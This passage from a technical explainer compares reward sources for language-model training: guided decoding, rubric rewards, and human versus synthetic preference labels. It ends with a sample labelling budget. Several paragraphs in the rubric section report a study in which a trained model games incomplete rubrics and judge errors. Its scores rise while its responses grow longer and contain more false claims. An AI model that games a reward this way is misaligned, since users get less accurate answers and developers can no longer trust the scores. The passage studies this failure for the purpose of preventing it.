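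Shen and colleagues conclude that checkable objectives benefit most from guided decoding, and subjective ones mostly from training. Their engagement results on mathematics support this, but their results on general questions don't, because guided decoding improved helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness more than training did. The helpfulness score rose from 0.58 to 0.67 with guided decoding and to 0.64 with training. Reward models both guided and graded the responses in this test, which could exaggerate the gains. The choice between training and guided decoding may therefore depend as much on the available computing power as on whether a program can check the attribute.

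### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one vague judgement with a list of specific criteria for each prompt. A language-model judge decides whether a response meets each one. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g_k* is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer matches the key.

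Suppose someone who takes blood thinners asks about ibuprofen. The rubric gives 5 points for mentioning the risk of bleeding, 3 for suggesting they ask a doctor and 2 for naming another painkiller. A response that does the first two earns 8 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.8. One that does all three scores 1, even if it recommends a dangerous dose of the other painkiller, because no criterion covers the dose.

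Rubrics can fail because the judge applies a criterion wrongly or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested both failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses.

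They measured the training judge's mistakes on criteria it had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of this credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion.

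A better judge couldn't fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

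The rubrics' content probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% covered accuracy or things to avoid. The trained model wrote much longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. The panel members are also language models, but such judges usually favour longer responses, so that bias doesn't explain why they preferred the shorter ones.

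*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. This may help with predictable rubrics, but it can't penalise an error that no criterion mentions. Developers can add criteria for common errors and keep using answer keys where they exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifier rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

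### Human and synthetic labels at equal cost

Reward models, judges and rubrics all substitute for human judgement, which a developer could instead pay for directly. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference labels at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, and a synthetic pair about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summarisation. A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

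A small language model wrote the synthetic conversations and responses, and Qwen-3-32B labelled the pairs by majority vote over 32 judgements. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the chosen responses, then ran DPO. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from existing human datasets.

Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tested both, up to $1,000. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, human data from HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only with 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000. The researchers describe the difference in budget as roughly a factor of 100. Human data could overtake synthetic data at a much lower budget, because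 they tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000.

On summarisation, human data never performed as well as synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate reached 0.72 with synthetic data and 0.59 with $13,000 of human data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources didn't help on either task.

Human labels also varied widely in quality. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, made all three models worse than before. Three to five trained annotators labelled each pair in HelpSteer3.

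The evaluation may favour synthetic data, because the judge was a language model and may have preferred the style that another language model had selected. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two of the researchers on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. This suggests that the judge is reasonable overall, but it could still have favoured the synthetic-trained model in most of the pairs where it disagreed with the researchers. The agreement rates also have a margin of error of about 12 points, because each is based on only 50 comparisons.

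The reference responses for helpfulness are also a problem because they came from HH-RLHF, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* criticises for its weak models and limited quality controls. The synthetic data copied HH-RLHF's structure but used a newer model's responses, so it may have been particularly good preparation for this test. The sources also differed in their prompts and responses, so the experiment compares whole datasets, not just human and model labels.

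The cost estimate errs in the other direction because it comes from older crowdworker data, while HelpSteer3 used several annotators per pair and specialists for some subjects. If four annotators labelled each pair at $1.30 apiece, 10,000 pairs would cost $52,000. A fairer test would have people and a model label the same responses, then have other people judge the models trained on each set of labels without knowing which set was used.

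### Spending a fixed labelling budget

A developer should pay first for whatever makes cheap labels trustworthy. Checking a few hundred answer keys can improve every label that depends on them, and a human-labelled test set shows whether a reward model or judge is working. Synthetic labels can then cover most of the training data. For example, here is one way to spend $5,000 on a model that answers both mathematics and general questions, at $1.30 per human judgement:

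| Purpose | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check answer keys | 500 answers | $650 |
| Audit the reward model or judge before training | 300 comparisons, three people each | $1,170 |
| Label general preference pairs with a model | 30,000 pairs | about $300 |
| Compare the trained model with the original | 300 comparisons, three people each | $1,170 |
| Correct the weaknesses that the audit finds | About 1,300 human judgements | about $1,700 |

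Specialists cost more, so a medical or legal model would need a larger budget or fewer judgements. If the budget is less than about $1,000, human labels are probably more useful for testing than for training. With more than $10,000, a developer who cares mainly about helpfulness could try training on human preferences, preferably after a smaller trial.

The best use of the last $1,700 is less certain. Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and synthetic data, though they didn't test human labels aimed at known weaknesses. Developers could instead use the new judgements to improve the reward model, so that each one influences many later labels. Nvidia did this on a larger scale for Nemotron-4. It trained a reward model on 10,000 human-labelled examples, then used it to label most of the preference data, which eventually grew to 300,000 pairs.
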